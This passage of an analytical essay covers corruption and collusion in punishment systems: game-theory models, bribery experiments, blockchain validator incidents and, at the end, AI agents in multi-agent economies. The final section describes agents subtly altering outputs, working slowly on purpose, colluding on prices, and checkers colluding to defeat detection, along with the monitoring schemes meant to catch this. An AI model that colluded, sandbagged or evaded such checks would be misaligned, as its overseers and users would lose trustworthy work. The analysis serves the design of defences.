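| Peer-punisher | −0.8 | −198 | 2.0 |
| Contributor | −0.8 | −198 | 2.0 |
| Defector | −0.4 | −197.6 | −0.4 |
| Corruptor | 2.05 | 2.05 | −0.75 |

Among pool-punishers, a corruptor earns more than anyone else, and raising the fine from 0.7 to 50 does not affect the corruptor. Only peer-punishers make corruption unprofitable.

Abdallah and colleagues calculated the long-run share of each strategy when players always copy higher earners and rarely experiment.

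| Strategy | Weak fines | Severe fines |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-punishers | 93% | 10% |
| Pool-punishers | 1% | 35% |
| Non-participants | 2% | 20% |
| Corruptors | 1% | 19% |
| Defectors | 2% | 11% |
| Contributors who don't punish | 1% | 3% |

In this calculation, new strategies appear so rarely that the whole population nearly always uses the same one. The figures are therefore best read as shares of time. Players contribute to the pot about 95% of the time with weak fines and about 49% of the time with severe fines.

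### Why severity backfires

Severe fines remove the peer-punishers, who would have punished the corruptors. Suppose one pool-punisher appears among 99 peer-punishers. Each peer-punisher shares a group with the newcomer in only 4 of 99 games, so the average fine is 4/99 of the full fine, B. If B is below about 17, this average is less than the newcomer's fee of 0.7, so the peer-punishers earn more than the newcomer and stay. If B is higher, they earn less and the population switches to the pool.

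Once everyone relies on the pool, corruptors take over. But a population of corruptors produces nothing, and each member pays 0.35 for protection from fines that nobody funds any more, so defectors and non-participants do better and replace them. Pool-punishers eventually return, because anyone can restart the pool once people have stopped playing. When B is above about 42, pool-punishers can also displace defectors directly. The cycle then repeats, with corruptors replacing the pool-punishers again.

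When fines are weak, the population moves away from peer punishment only if contributors who never punish spread by chance, a slow process described in the first section.

Even an authority that can impose a fine of 200 units couldn't demand a bribe much larger than the fixed 0.35. The corruptor in the table earns 2.4 before paying any bribe, and a player who obeys the authority earns 1.3, so players would rather obey than pay more than 1.1. A player deciding whether to cheat compares obeying with the cheapest way of escaping the fine, so once the fine exceeds the bribe, raising it further adds no deterrence.

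### Citizens who pay taxes and also punish

Abdallah and colleagues then added hybrid punishers, who contribute to the pot, pay the fee and also fine cheats directly. The researchers compare these hybrids to people who pay taxes but also bring lawsuits or serve on juries. With severe fines, hybrids dominate the population about 96% of the time (95% in the supplement to the 2013 preprint), and raising the fine no longer reduces cooperation.

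Hybrids rely on both the authority's fines and direct fines. The authority's fines stop members from saving the fee and relying on peer punishment alone, while direct fines stop corruptors. In a group with four hybrids, a corruptor earns −0.75, whereas a fifth hybrid would earn 1.3. A corruptor can buy off one authority with a single payment but would have to buy off each hybrid separately. On the figures in the table, corruption stops being profitable once slightly more than a quarter of an otherwise pool-punishing population also punishes directly.

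This repair stops severe fines from doing harm, but Abdallah and colleagues acknowledge that the authority's fines on non-payers don't raise overall cooperation in their model. Hybrids also earn less than peer-punishers when everyone behaves, because they keep paying the fee. The model leaves out reasons for having a central authority, such as pooling many people's views on who is guilty.

The free-rider problem also persists among hybrids. When nobody cheats, a pool-punisher who leaves direct punishment to others earns exactly as much as a hybrid. Such members can spread by chance until the population no longer punishes directly, and corruptors can then take advantage. If the authority also fined members who didn't punish directly, hybrids would always dominate the population. Abdallah and colleagues point out that many legal systems do something similar by fining people who pay their taxes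 but don't register for jury duty.

In another model, from *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), an institution judges people's reputations, and regular audits of its members can keep bribers from spreading. *Bribe and Punishment* models officials who demand bribes from citizens. If citizens who complain get the whole bribe back after a prosecution, honest officials prevail unless nearly every citizen pays without complaining. If they get back only part of it, honest officials die out when enough citizens pay without complaining, however many honest officials there were at the start.

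### When bribes pay the enforcers

The model of Abdallah and colleagues doesn't add the bribe to anyone's earnings, but *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) gives it to the punishers. The population consists of contributors, defectors and pool-punishers. Each defector offers bribes with some probability, and each punisher accepts them with some probability. If a punisher accepts, the defector pays the bribe instead of the fine.

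In one of their examples, every defector offers a bribe and punishers accept 80% of the time. By their formulas, the population settles at about 56% punishers, 25% contributors and just under 20% defectors. If the fine doubles from 0.5 to 1, fewer punishers are needed, so their share falls to 36% and the share of contributors rises to 45%. The share of defectors stays the same, because the population settles only when there are enough of them for their bribes to cover the punishers' fee.

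However, this steady outcome depends on the odd assumption that punishers receive more than defectors pay. In the example, a defector pays 0.1 units and the punisher receives 0.8. Under the conditions that Liu and colleagues derive, a steady mixture is impossible without such a gap. If punishers receive only what defectors pay, the population either cycles or ends with everyone defecting. In a cycle, defectors exploit contributors, punishers profit from the defectors' bribes, and contributors return once there are too few defectors left to support the punishers.

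With the same fee and contribution but no bribery, everyone ends up defecting, because the fund doesn't fine contributors who refuse to pay for it. Bribes sustain cooperation only by serving as the enforcers' wages. An honest wage may sustain it better. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, found that small payments from cooperators to punishers can destabilise a corrupt society and allow honest punishment to spread. Blockchain validator rewards are a payment of this kind, although validators usually receive them whether or not they have enforced anything.

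### Bribable leaders in the laboratory

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment that Muthukrishna had published a year earlier with Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich. The 274 participants, recruited in Canada, played public goods games in groups of four to seven, with 10 points each per round. In each round the software picked one player at random as leader and gave that player tax money to spend on punishing others. In the bribery version, players could also give points to the leader, who then chose for each player whether to accept the points, punish the player or do nothing.

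Each point in the pot returned 0.3 points to every member in groups with a poor economy and 0.6 in groups with a rich one. To test whether more severe punishment helped, the researchers let weak leaders take 1 point from a player for each tax point they spent and strong leaders take 3.

Contributions to the pot were 25% lower when players could bribe the leader. Strong leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe that weak leaders had, but they were hardly more likely to punish. In a poor economy, leaders have a clear incentive to take bribes, because ten points in bribes are worth ten points to the leader, while ten points in the pot are worth only three. A leader with more power to punish can also put more pressure on players to pay. In poor economies, strong leaders raised contributions when bribery was impossible and lowered them when it was allowed.

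Muthukrishna and his co-authors also tried two forms of transparency. Partial transparency showed everyone how much the leader had put into the pot. Full transparency also showed every contribution and bribe, without names, and what the leader had done about each. The table shows how much contributions changed, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely contributions varied.

| Economy and leader | Effect of allowing bribes | Effect of adding partial transparency | Effect of adding full transparency |
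|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, weak | −0.21 | −0.10 | About 0 |
| Poor, strong | −0.53 | About 0 | +0.47 |
| Rich, weak | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Rich, strong | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Bribery did more damage under strong leaders in both economies. But full transparency also worked best under strong leaders, and in the poor economy it restored contributions almost to the level without bribery. It failed when the leader was weak and the economy was poor. Muthukrishna argues that people there learn from transparency only that others contribute little and what the going price of a bribe is.

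Another version forced leaders to put all their points into the pot, which gave them an interest in its success, much as a stake does for a validator. The researchers report it only in their supplement because a leader's own contribution makes up so much of the pot in a small group. Payoffs alone did not explain the leaders' behavior, since those who had lived in more corrupt countries were somewhat more willing to take bribes under the same rules.

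*Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (Liu and Chen, 2022) models this experiment and reaches a more conditional result. Bribery reduces cooperation if contributors pay more bribes than defectors do. If defectors pay more, bribes act as a tax on defection and can help. In that case, strong leaders help in a poor economy but can do harm in a rich one. In the examples that compare leaders, 60% of the punishment falls on contributors, which hurts them most when there are few of them to share it. Unlike in ordinary bribery, paying a bribe in the model doesn't reduce a player's chance of punishment, so the experiment is better evidence about what happens when people can pay to avoid punishment.

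### One authority or many validators

Immunity is harder to buy on a blockchain than in either the model or the experiment, where one payment to one authority or leader is enough. Chung and Liu-Zhang show that offenders need a coalition above a threshold to escape slashing. *Supervised cooperation on interdependent public goods games* (2024) is closer to a blockchain because fair referees compete with corrupt ones, but each referee can still punish without the others' votes.

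Suppose again that 1,000 validators have each staked 500,000 dollars, and that 667 of them can keep evidence out of the ledger. Some validators have already signed conflicting blocks and will lose their whole stakes if the evidence gets in. It is too late for them to obey the rules, so they would pay almost any sum up to the penalty. The table shows the most they could offer the others to suppress the evidence.

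| Offenders | Stake they could lose | Others they must bribe | Most they could offer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 666 | $750 |
| 10 | $5 million | 657 | $7,600 |
| 100 | $50 million | 567 | $88,000 |
| 300 | $150 million | 367 | $409,000 |

A lone offender can't easily escape a harsh penalty, because they would have to bribe hundreds of validators with little money. Three hundred offenders together can offer each of the others nearly the value of a full stake. Doubling every stake would double these offers, and slashing would still not punish validators for leaving out evidence. If the 367 validators being bribed would accept 50,000 dollars each, each of the 300 offenders would pay about 61,000 dollars. Raising the penalty above that amount would then not deter them any further. Harsher penalties therefore help against small groups, but they help against large groups only when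 enough of the other validators can't be bribed.

The experiment also points to the danger that enforcers will use penalties to extort money. A cartel can't threaten to slash an innocent validator for double signing, because it can't forge the signatures. Penalties for inactivity are easier to abuse, because a cartel may make a validator look absent by leaving that validator's votes out of its blocks. A harsher penalty would make this threat more frightening.

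Harsh fines backfire in the model in a way that has no close equivalent on a blockchain, though. The model's authority fines peer-punishers who don't pay its fee, whereas slashing takes nothing from a user who checks the ledger independently.

### Copying success and calculating it

Players in these models copy whoever earns more, so corruption spreads only after somebody has tried it and profited. A company that runs validators can calculate the profit from an attack nobody has tried, and it can have far more influence than one player in a population of 100. The models may therefore understate how suddenly collusion could begin. They may also exaggerate the endless cycles, because companies that foresee the collapse have a reason not to start a cycle.

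Imitation may still describe small operators who choose software or a staking service by its past returns. Zhang and Tian (2022), in *On Blockchain We Cooperate*, model validators who learn this way and find three stable outcomes: all honest, all dishonest, or a mix, depending on the starting conditions. *Reward Mechanism for Blockchains Using Evolutionary Game Theory* (2021) likewise finds that with adequate penalties both universal honesty and universal malice are stable. Validators who calculate their payoffs faced the same two possibilities in the bribery model of Karakostas and colleagues, so penalties may fail to rescue a corrupted ledger whether validators imitate or calculate.

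Zhang and Tian recommend raising rewards and lowering costs, both relative to punishments. A harsher punishment lowers relative costs, but it also lowers relative rewards unless rewards rise as well.

### Who would be the hybrid punisher?

The closest equivalent to a hybrid on a blockchain may be a user who pays the ordinary fees that support validators, runs software to check their work, and would leave for an honest fork if they cheated. Bribing the validators doesn't buy off such users. But while each hybrid in the model takes 0.7 from a corruptor whatever the others do, one user who leaves a corrupted ledger takes almost nothing from the attackers, and a fork succeeds only if many leave together.

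Exchanges and large merchants fit the role better. An exchange that checks the ledger itself can refuse deposits of stolen coins without waiting for a fork. The thief then has to find another buyer, and each refusal makes the theft less profitable. If one exchange takes a bribe to accept the coins, the others can still refuse them, but the thief may need only one large exchange.

Hybrids would also be harder to sustain than in the model, where direct punishment uses no resources until somebody cheats, so members who neglect it spread only by chance. A user who checks every block spends time and money on it even in years without an attack, and so does slightly worse than one who doesn't. The number of checkers is therefore likely to fall the longer a ledger goes without an attack.

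A rule like the fine for avoiding jury duty could slow this decline, but most users have no deposit from which to take a fine. Validators, who do have deposits, could face random tests like those Lee proposes for rollups. Augur's deadline for choosing a fork puts similar pressure on its token holders. Neither rule can make an exchange turn away a profitable customer, so whether it does still depends on its interest in the ledger, its reputation or the law.

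## What validators have done in practice

Several exchanges, validators and large token holders have had to decide whether to act against a theft or a corrupt vote. News reports often call such episodes collusion, a word that covers at least four different things. Bribery means paying validators or voters for a decision they would not otherwise make. Open coordination means agreeing to do something outside the ledger's normal operation, such as halting it. Under legal pressure, validators or voters act alike because each fears the same authority. In concentrated voting, one or a few owners hold enough votes to decide a matter without persuading anyone else.

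Nobody has proved bribery in any of the best-documented incidents. Most of them combine the other three.

### Freezing a thief's money

On 22 May 2025 an attacker drained about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the proof-of-stake blockchain Sui. The attacker moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators froze the rest, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The validators did this by refusing to process any transaction the attacker signed, the same method a coalition would use to censor honest users. *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* quotes the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, as saying that many validators were "ignoring transactions on those addresses until further notice".

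The freeze left $162 million that nobody could spend, because only the thief's signature could move it. The validators then voted on a software change that would let another address act for the thief's two accounts in two transactions specified in advance. The Sui Foundation reports that, excluding its own stake, validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. Coinlive adds that 1.5% abstained and 7.2% did not take part, which leaves about 0.4% that could have voted no. Token holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another while voting was open.

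The money went to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the Foundation and the auditor OtterSec held two each. Cetus planned to cover the missing $61 million from its own funds and a loan from the Foundation. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares the vote with the one that split Ethereum after the theft from The DAO, but Sui had no sizeable minority to keep a rival version of the chain going. Validators also had little reason not to punish the thief, since refusing to process transactions with the stolen coins lost them a few fees at most and they had an interest in Sui's reputation.

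A more disruptive case occurred in September 2026 on Neutron, a small blockchain in the Cosmos family that had gone into maintenance mode in June. Someone spent $20,199 on its voting tokens and passed a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover", according to Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*. The proposal gave the buyer control of two applications that held about $9.5 million, roughly 470 times what the votes had cost.

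A pause on Neutron trapped about $5 million of this. The attacker had already moved some of the rest to Cosmos Hub, a larger blockchain in the same family, so the Hub's validators halted their whole network for more than 24 hours. Molly White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the validators used the halt to move about 1.73 million ATOM, the Hub's currency, out of the attacker's wallet. Protos puts the amount at 1.2 million ATOM, worth over $2.2 million. About $1.8 million escaped to Ethereum.

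The Hub's validators had less outside supervision than Sui's. White says the rescued coins went to a wallet controlled by a group of companies that run validators, so the people who stopped the network also took custody of the money. Neither White nor Protos mentions a vote by ATOM holders. Everyone who used the Hub lost access to it for a day so that users of another blockchain could get some of their money back.

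Validators can halt the Hub without a vote. They did so again on 30 November 2026, stopping it for 12 hours to repair a security flaw that nobody had yet exploited. AltcoinLog's *Cosmos Hub restarts after 12-hour halt for binary-only security patch* (2026) describes how they agreed on a stopping point outside the ledger and waited for a new program, whose source code the developers withheld so that attackers couldn't identify the flaw. The network could restart once validators with 67% of the voting power had installed the program, and more than 90% were back within 15 minutes of the restart. Validators can evidently act together within hours, but in this case they relied on software whose source code they couldn't read, which gives its developers considerable power.

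### Who makes up the community

Arbitrum, a rollup on Ethereum, has a 12-member council for emergencies. In April 2026, nine members voted to freeze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, that came from a theft at the Kelp protocol. Only Arbitrum's token holders can now release it. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that the council acted with information from law enforcement about the thief's identity, which is not the same as acting under orders. One member described countless hours of debate. Several users objected that a network isn't decentralized if a council can freeze money on it.

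Small groups like this one carry out most emergency interventions. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) covers 705 attacks and failures from 2016 to 2026 and examines 52 interventions in detail. In 38 of the 52, a few people holding special keys could act by themselves. Councils and committees accounted for nine, and votes or community-wide decisions for five. The key holders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes and the councils in 60 to 90 minutes. Votes and community-wide decisions took days or weeks, by which time a thief has usually moved the money.

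Elem and Talmon also judge that somebody could in principle have frozen or paused something in 601 of the 705 cases. Somebody did so in 130 of them, which involved $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion lost or at risk in all 601. The average was about $58 million where somebody intervened and $4.4 million where nobody did. People seem to intervene mainly when a great deal of money is at stake, although large projects may simply be better prepared.

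This only partly supports the view that community judgement ends the regress. Outsiders and insiders do step in against large thefts, often for no obvious profit. But those who act in time are usually a handful of people whom the rest of the community trusted in advance, and they could misuse the powers that let them intervene. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 already had a working function for freezing funds and another 19 could add one with minor changes.

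### Filtering under sanctions

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where payments on a blockchain come from. Ethereum's rules stayed the same, but much of the network stopped carrying transactions that involved Tornado Cash.

Most Ethereum validators get their blocks from specialised builders through relays, which offer the blocks to whichever validator is next in turn. The *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) explains that a relay first shows the validator only a short summary of the most profitable block, and hands over the contents after the validator has signed. A validator connected to a relay that filters out sanctioned transactions therefore takes part in the filtering without seeing what was left out. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) found that a single relay, run by Flashbots, carried nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks, and that several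 relays refused sanctioned transactions to comply with the US Treasury.

The handbook reports that at one point 79% of all blocks complied with the sanctions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) counted only blocks that came through relays and found that filtering relays at first supplied more than 80% of them. Their share later fell but remained significant. Every relay that promised to filter let some sanctioned transactions through.

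If 80% of blocks leave out a transaction, it waits five blocks on average instead of one. On Ethereum that is about a minute, and the chance of waiting more than four minutes is around 1%. The effect would have been far worse if the validators who bought filtered blocks had also refused to vote for other validators' blocks that contained sanctioned transactions. With more than two-thirds of the stake, they could have excluded those transactions permanently. A cartel needs its members to punish those who defect, but nobody did so here, and blocks containing sanctioned transactions continued to enter the ledger.

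Legal pressure explains this pattern better than a conspiracy does. Each relay company had its own reason to obey the Treasury and didn't need to trust or pay the others. Validators were closer to free riding, since avoiding the filtering relays could mean giving up the most profitable block. Competition from other relays reduced the filtering without any penalty, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that Tornado Cash use fell earliest and furthest on Ethereum. A one-minute delay can hardly explain that drop, and many users presumably stayed away because they feared the law themselves.

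Validators on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance, look more like a cartel. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that they enforce a minimum fee of 3 gwei (a unit of price for computation) but sometimes use private lists to insert their own transactions at 1 gwei. Most of them also keep permanent connections to the major builders. The shared minimum means users pay higher fees, but it doesn't prove a secret agreement, because validators may be following a published recommendation or the same default settings.

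### Owners with enough votes

Token holders on Steem, a social media blockchain, elect its 20 main validators, called witnesses. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought 30% of all the tokens. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* recounts that the witnesses then froze them. Because Sun had not stolen the tokens, the witnesses were punishing him for what he might do.

Steem's voting rules made their fear reasonable. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains that each account could vote for up to 30 witnesses, and every vote carried the account's full weight. A holder with 30% of the tokens could give 20 candidates the full weight of that 30% each. The other holders could outvote them only by putting more than 30% behind the same rival candidates, and the study found that just 12 of the 30 largest holders used all their votes. Sun eventually won control after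 exchanges voted with their customers' tokens, and his opponents left to start Hive. Each side could accuse the other of collusion, and the protocol had no rule for deciding who was right.

The betting site Polymarket had a similar problem in 2025. It settles bets through a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set time, between two hours and two days. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of answers are challenged. Holders of UMA's token vote on the challenged answers, much as in Buterin's SchellingCoin, and voters who give the wrong answer lose part of their stake.

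In March 2025, UMA's voters had to decide whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with Donald Trump. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) lists a report by The Block in which Polymarket called the outcome an "unprecedented" governance attack by a large UMA holder. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) uses the case to show how voters may become afraid to vote for the truth after a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer. It finds that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any answer they liked.

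UMA's designers meant to make corruption unprofitable. An attacker would have to buy most of the tokens, which should cost more than any false answer could earn. But someone who already owns the tokens doesn't have to buy them, and still has them after the vote. Their only loss is any drop in the token's price caused by the false answer, which also makes the next attack cheaper for everyone else.

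A second dispute followed in July 2025, when WIRED reported a "rebellion" among Polymarket's users over a bet on Volodymyr Zelensky's clothing. It is weaker evidence of misconduct, because honest people can disagree about whether an outfit counts as a suit. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) reports that UMA's software has since added an option to let only approved addresses propose answers. That may reduce the number of bad proposals, but it doesn't change who holds the votes when a proposal is challenged.

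### Who paid, and who was penalized

No report on these incidents describes a validator losing its stake to slashing, although UMA's rules slash token holders who vote against the winning answer. The table shows who bore the main losses and whether those who acted together faced an automatic penalty.

| Incident | Who bore the loss | Automatic penalty reported |
|---|---|---|
| Steem, 2020 | Sun while his tokens were frozen, then the witnesses who had opposed him | None |
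| Filtering on Ethereum, from 2022 | People whose transactions had to wait | None |
| Polymarket's mineral-deal bet, 2025 | Those who had bet on the other answer | Only for voters who opposed the winning answer |
| Sui, 2025 | The thief, and Cetus for the money that escaped | None |
| Neutron and Cosmos Hub, 2026 | Users of the two applications, and users of the Hub for a day | None |
| Arbitrum, 2026 | Whoever controlled the frozen ether | None |

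The only automatic penalty was UMA's, and it fell on dissenting voters. UMA's software cannot check what Ukraine agreed to, so it treats the winning answer as correct and takes tokens from everyone who voted against it. A holder with enough votes to impose a false answer can therefore make honest voters lose tokens for opposing it.

The other actions broke no rule that slashing covers. Validators can leave a transaction out of a block, stop their machines or install new software without signing conflicting blocks. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether slashing deters double signing, but they show that validators and voters can take or withhold large sums in ways that slashing does not punish.

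In the Sui and Cosmos Hub cases, the validators were also judging an outsider. In an earlier dispute on Cosmos Hub, they had to judge one another. Neutron relied at the time on the Hub's validators, and two of them appeared to have signed conflicting blocks during a software upgrade, apparently by accident. Blockworks' *Cosmos community split on how to deal with 'accidental' double-signing* reports that the penalty wasn't yet automatic, because people worried that a fault on a new blockchain might get innocent validators slashed, so the Hub's community had to decide whether to impose it.

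Neutron's founder, Avril Dutheil, opposed a penalty. She argued in Blockworks' *Cosmos governance considers penalizing validators for Neutron standstill* that validators who hadn't meant to attack the network should keep their stakes, and that the fear of losing them makes validators slow to help a new blockchain launch or restart. Her argument is sensible for accidents, but validators who had colluded would also say it was an accident, and a community that depends on them to keep the network running has a reason to believe them. With an automatic rule, the community at least wouldn't have to decide whether to believe them.

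### The missing attacks

As of 2023, Zhang and colleagues knew of no major cryptocurrency that had suffered the kind of bribery attack they studied. No well-documented case has appeared since, even though, in theory, small validators should accept very small bribes and contracts can make the deal safe for both sides.

Penalties may be the reason. If validators believe that slashing will work, buying a double signature costs about as much as the stake. Attackers do capture votes that no penalty protects when those votes are cheap enough, as the attack on Neutron showed. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* describes another case, from 2021, in which someone bought 4% of Yuan Finance's voting tokens and passed a proposal that let them create new tokens almost without limit. By contrast, *Blockchain Governance: An Empirical Analysis of User Engagement on DAOs* (2024) calculates that an outsider would have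 had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on tokens to change most votes in four large organizations.

That comparison supports the idea that price deters attackers, but it is about buying tokens to vote with, not bribing the people who already hold them. In the same four organizations, the three or four largest holders together could have decided almost every vote. A briber would have had to persuade only those few people, and might have done so for much less than the price of their tokens.

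Large owners may refuse to collude because they have the most to lose from a fall in the token's price. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) gives an example from MakerDAO, a lending system whose token holders could vote to replace the program that governs it. In late 2019 a blog post described how an attacker might gather enough votes to take over the system. The next day the number of tokens defending the current program began to rise sharply, from about 75,000 to 160,000. One holder added about 66,000, possibly to prevent an attack. If so, one large owner provided most of the added defence for everyone, as one would expect if the size of an owner's stake matters.

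Altruism is harder to identify. The jurors in the Kleros trial turned down guaranteed bribes, but the sums were small and many of them wanted the project to succeed. Sui's validators helped strangers recover their money, which also protected the reputation of a network that pays them. Neither case shows anyone giving up a large sum for the sake of others.

Attackers may also have had easier ways to steal than bribing validators. The 601 attacks that Elem and Talmon consider stoppable exploited technical faults and involved about $16 million each on average. A person can exploit a software fault without accomplices, but bribing hundreds of validators requires making an offer that any of them could report. If so, bribery has been rare because software has been weak, and it could become more common as software improves.

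Finally, some bribery may have gone unnoticed. This is unlikely for the largest attacks, since users would see two finalized histories or a long reversal, and a public bribery contract leaves a permanent record. A private payment to three or four large token holders would leave much less evidence. Abuse can stay hidden for a long time even on a public ledger. *No Place to Hide* (2026) examined trades on the blockchain Tron that people had sent through channels meant to protect them, and found 38,567 attacks in which someone traded just before and after one of these trades for profit. It traced the attacks to four entities behind 12 trading programs, the largest of which had been active for almost two years. The study doesn't establish that validators took part, but it shows that researchers can find this kind of abuse when they look for it.

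Each explanation leads to a different prediction.

| Why large bribery attacks are missing | What one should find if this is the main reason |
|---|---|
| Penalties deter validators | Bribes appear first for actions that slashing doesn't cover, and attacks increase where a ledger lowers its penalties |
| Validators fear a fall in the price | Owners who have protected themselves against a fall, or who vote with other people's tokens, accept bribes more readily |
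| Validators are altruistic | Most refuse even a large, anonymous offer that would leave the price unchanged |
| Attackers have easier targets | Bribery becomes more common as faults in software become rarer |
| Nobody has noticed | Searches of old records turn up payments shortly before suspicious votes |

The last prediction is the easiest to test, and UMA is a good place to start because its votes and Polymarket's bets are both public. Researchers could check whether large token holders tend to vote for answers they have bet on. If they do, they are serving their own interests without needing a bribe. If they have no bets but regularly receive payments from people who do, that would be strong evidence of bribery.

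The main obstacle is establishing ownership. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* warns that an address identifies who carried out an action on the ledger, not necessarily who profits from it. One person may own several of the 13 wallets that control UMA's votes, and an exchange's wallet may hold tokens for thousands of customers. Exchanges know who their customers are, so a court or regulator that can demand their records may be able to identify owners when the ledger alone is not enough.

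## Would AI agents escape the problem?

In all those incidents, people decided whether to freeze money, halt a network or outvote an opponent. AI agents could trade on a ledger that validators police, run the validators, or watch the validators for a user and choose which fork to follow.

Among humans, the problem depends on four facts: checking and punishing take effort, people can't easily commit themselves in advance, each person decides separately, and anger leads some people to punish even when doing so leaves them worse off. Software could change all four, though some of the changes would help colluders.

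### Agents under the validators' rules

An AI agent that trades on a ledger is a potential free rider. Whether it can feel anger doesn't matter, because the protocol does the punishing. A deposit also lets it commit to a deal with a stranger, but the penalty still has to reach the agent at fault.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, ask which measures against human cartels would work on AI agents. Penalties can work in principle. The paper describes a simulation by Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. The collusion almost disappeared once the researchers imposed a large enough penalty on programs that charged more than the market average. The researchers built the penalty into the simulation, so nobody could block it.

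Idowu and colleagues expect several problems with penalties. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent caused a collusive result, especially if the agents reached it without exchanging messages. An owner can copy a penalized agent, alter it slightly and launch the copy with a clean record. Penalties that are too broad may also deter agents from useful cooperation.

A deposit deals with relaunched agents better than a reputation does, because an owner who launches a new copy doesn't get the confiscated money back. However, a deposit doesn't help identify the culprit.

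### AgentCity's deterrence condition

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy for agents with different owners. The agents vote on rules and publish them as smart contracts, ordinary software carries out the work, and humans settle disputes. Each agent's human owner bears its penalties. Ruan and Zhang work at the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain for AI agents, so they have a stake in the idea.

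In their model, a single agent has no reason to cheat if

P_eff × s_min × slash rate > δ × V_m.

- P_eff is the effective chance of detection.
- s_min is the smallest stake an agent may post for the job.
- The slash rate is the share of that stake that a cheat loses.
- V_m is the value of the job, and δ is the share of it that a cheat could take.

The left-hand side resembles q × s in the first section's refusal condition, but q was the chance that a penalty would execute, while P_eff is only the chance that somebody detects the offence. This condition assumes that the penalty follows detection.

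The table shows Ruan and Zhang's estimates of the chance of detection under three kinds of check.

| Kind of cheating | Comparing hashes | Three agents check, two must agree | A human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a different output | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Subtly changing the meaning | About 0 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Wasting computing resources | About 0 | About 0 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
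| Working slowly on purpose | About 0 | 0.67 | Over 0.90 |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Comparing hashes shows whether an agent delivered the output it had committed to, but not whether that output is correct. If an agent summarises a contract and reverses one clause, the hash still matches. If nobody can detect the change some other way, the threat of losing a stake won't deter the agent, however large the stake is.

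Ruan and Zhang assumed these figures and give no data for them. Their main experiments were still in progress when they published. For subtle changes of meaning under redundant checks, they use the midpoint, 0.5, as their main estimate.

### When the checkers collude

Some of the checkers may be working with the cheat. Let k be the number of checkers, c the number who collude, t the number who must agree, and p the chance that an honest checker notices the cheating. Ruan and Zhang put the chance of detection at

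1 − (1 − p)^(k − c) if k − c is at least t, and zero otherwise.

This formula mixes two voting rules. A single objection exposes the cheat when honest checkers are in the majority but has no effect when they are in the minority. If two votes out of three are enough to accept a result, one objection should fail in both cases. With one colluder, the cheat would then succeed if either honest checker is fooled. The table compares the formula with each rule applied consistently, for three checkers and a p of 0.5.

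| Colluding checkers | Ruan and Zhang's formula | Two votes accept the result | One objection blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ruan and Zhang's average detection chance of 80.5% corresponds to a 12% chance that any given checker colludes. They calculate that a $100,000 job then needs a stake of at least $376,000, and they recommend three times that, about $1.13 million. If two votes are enough to accept a result, the average chance of detection falls to 41% and the minimum stake rises to about $740,000. In either case, an agent would have to lock up several times the value of the job, which would exclude most small operators.

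Checkers that run the same model may also make the same mistakes. By Ruan and Zhang's formula, three checkers that always agree catch no more cheating than one, so the average chance of detection falls to 48% and the minimum stake rises to $631,000. Adding more copies would help very little. Under the strict two-vote rule, however, identical checkers would do slightly better than independent ones, because they would object together. A cheat with access to the same model could also try different wordings on its own copy until one passed. Ruan and Zhang therefore want checkers to use models from several companies.

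### The panel above the agents

AgentCity's final enforcers are a panel of at least five people, and preferably seven, who can freeze agents, order penalties and amend the basic rules. No member may judge a case that involves their own agent. A two-thirds majority of the panel, or five votes out of seven, can confiscate a member's deposit.

Ruan and Zhang assume that each of the seven members deposits a seventh of the job's value. For a $100,000 job, bribing five of them would cost at least five deposits, or about $71,000. Ruan and Zhang call such bribery economically irrational, but that is true only if the briber stands to gain less than that amount.

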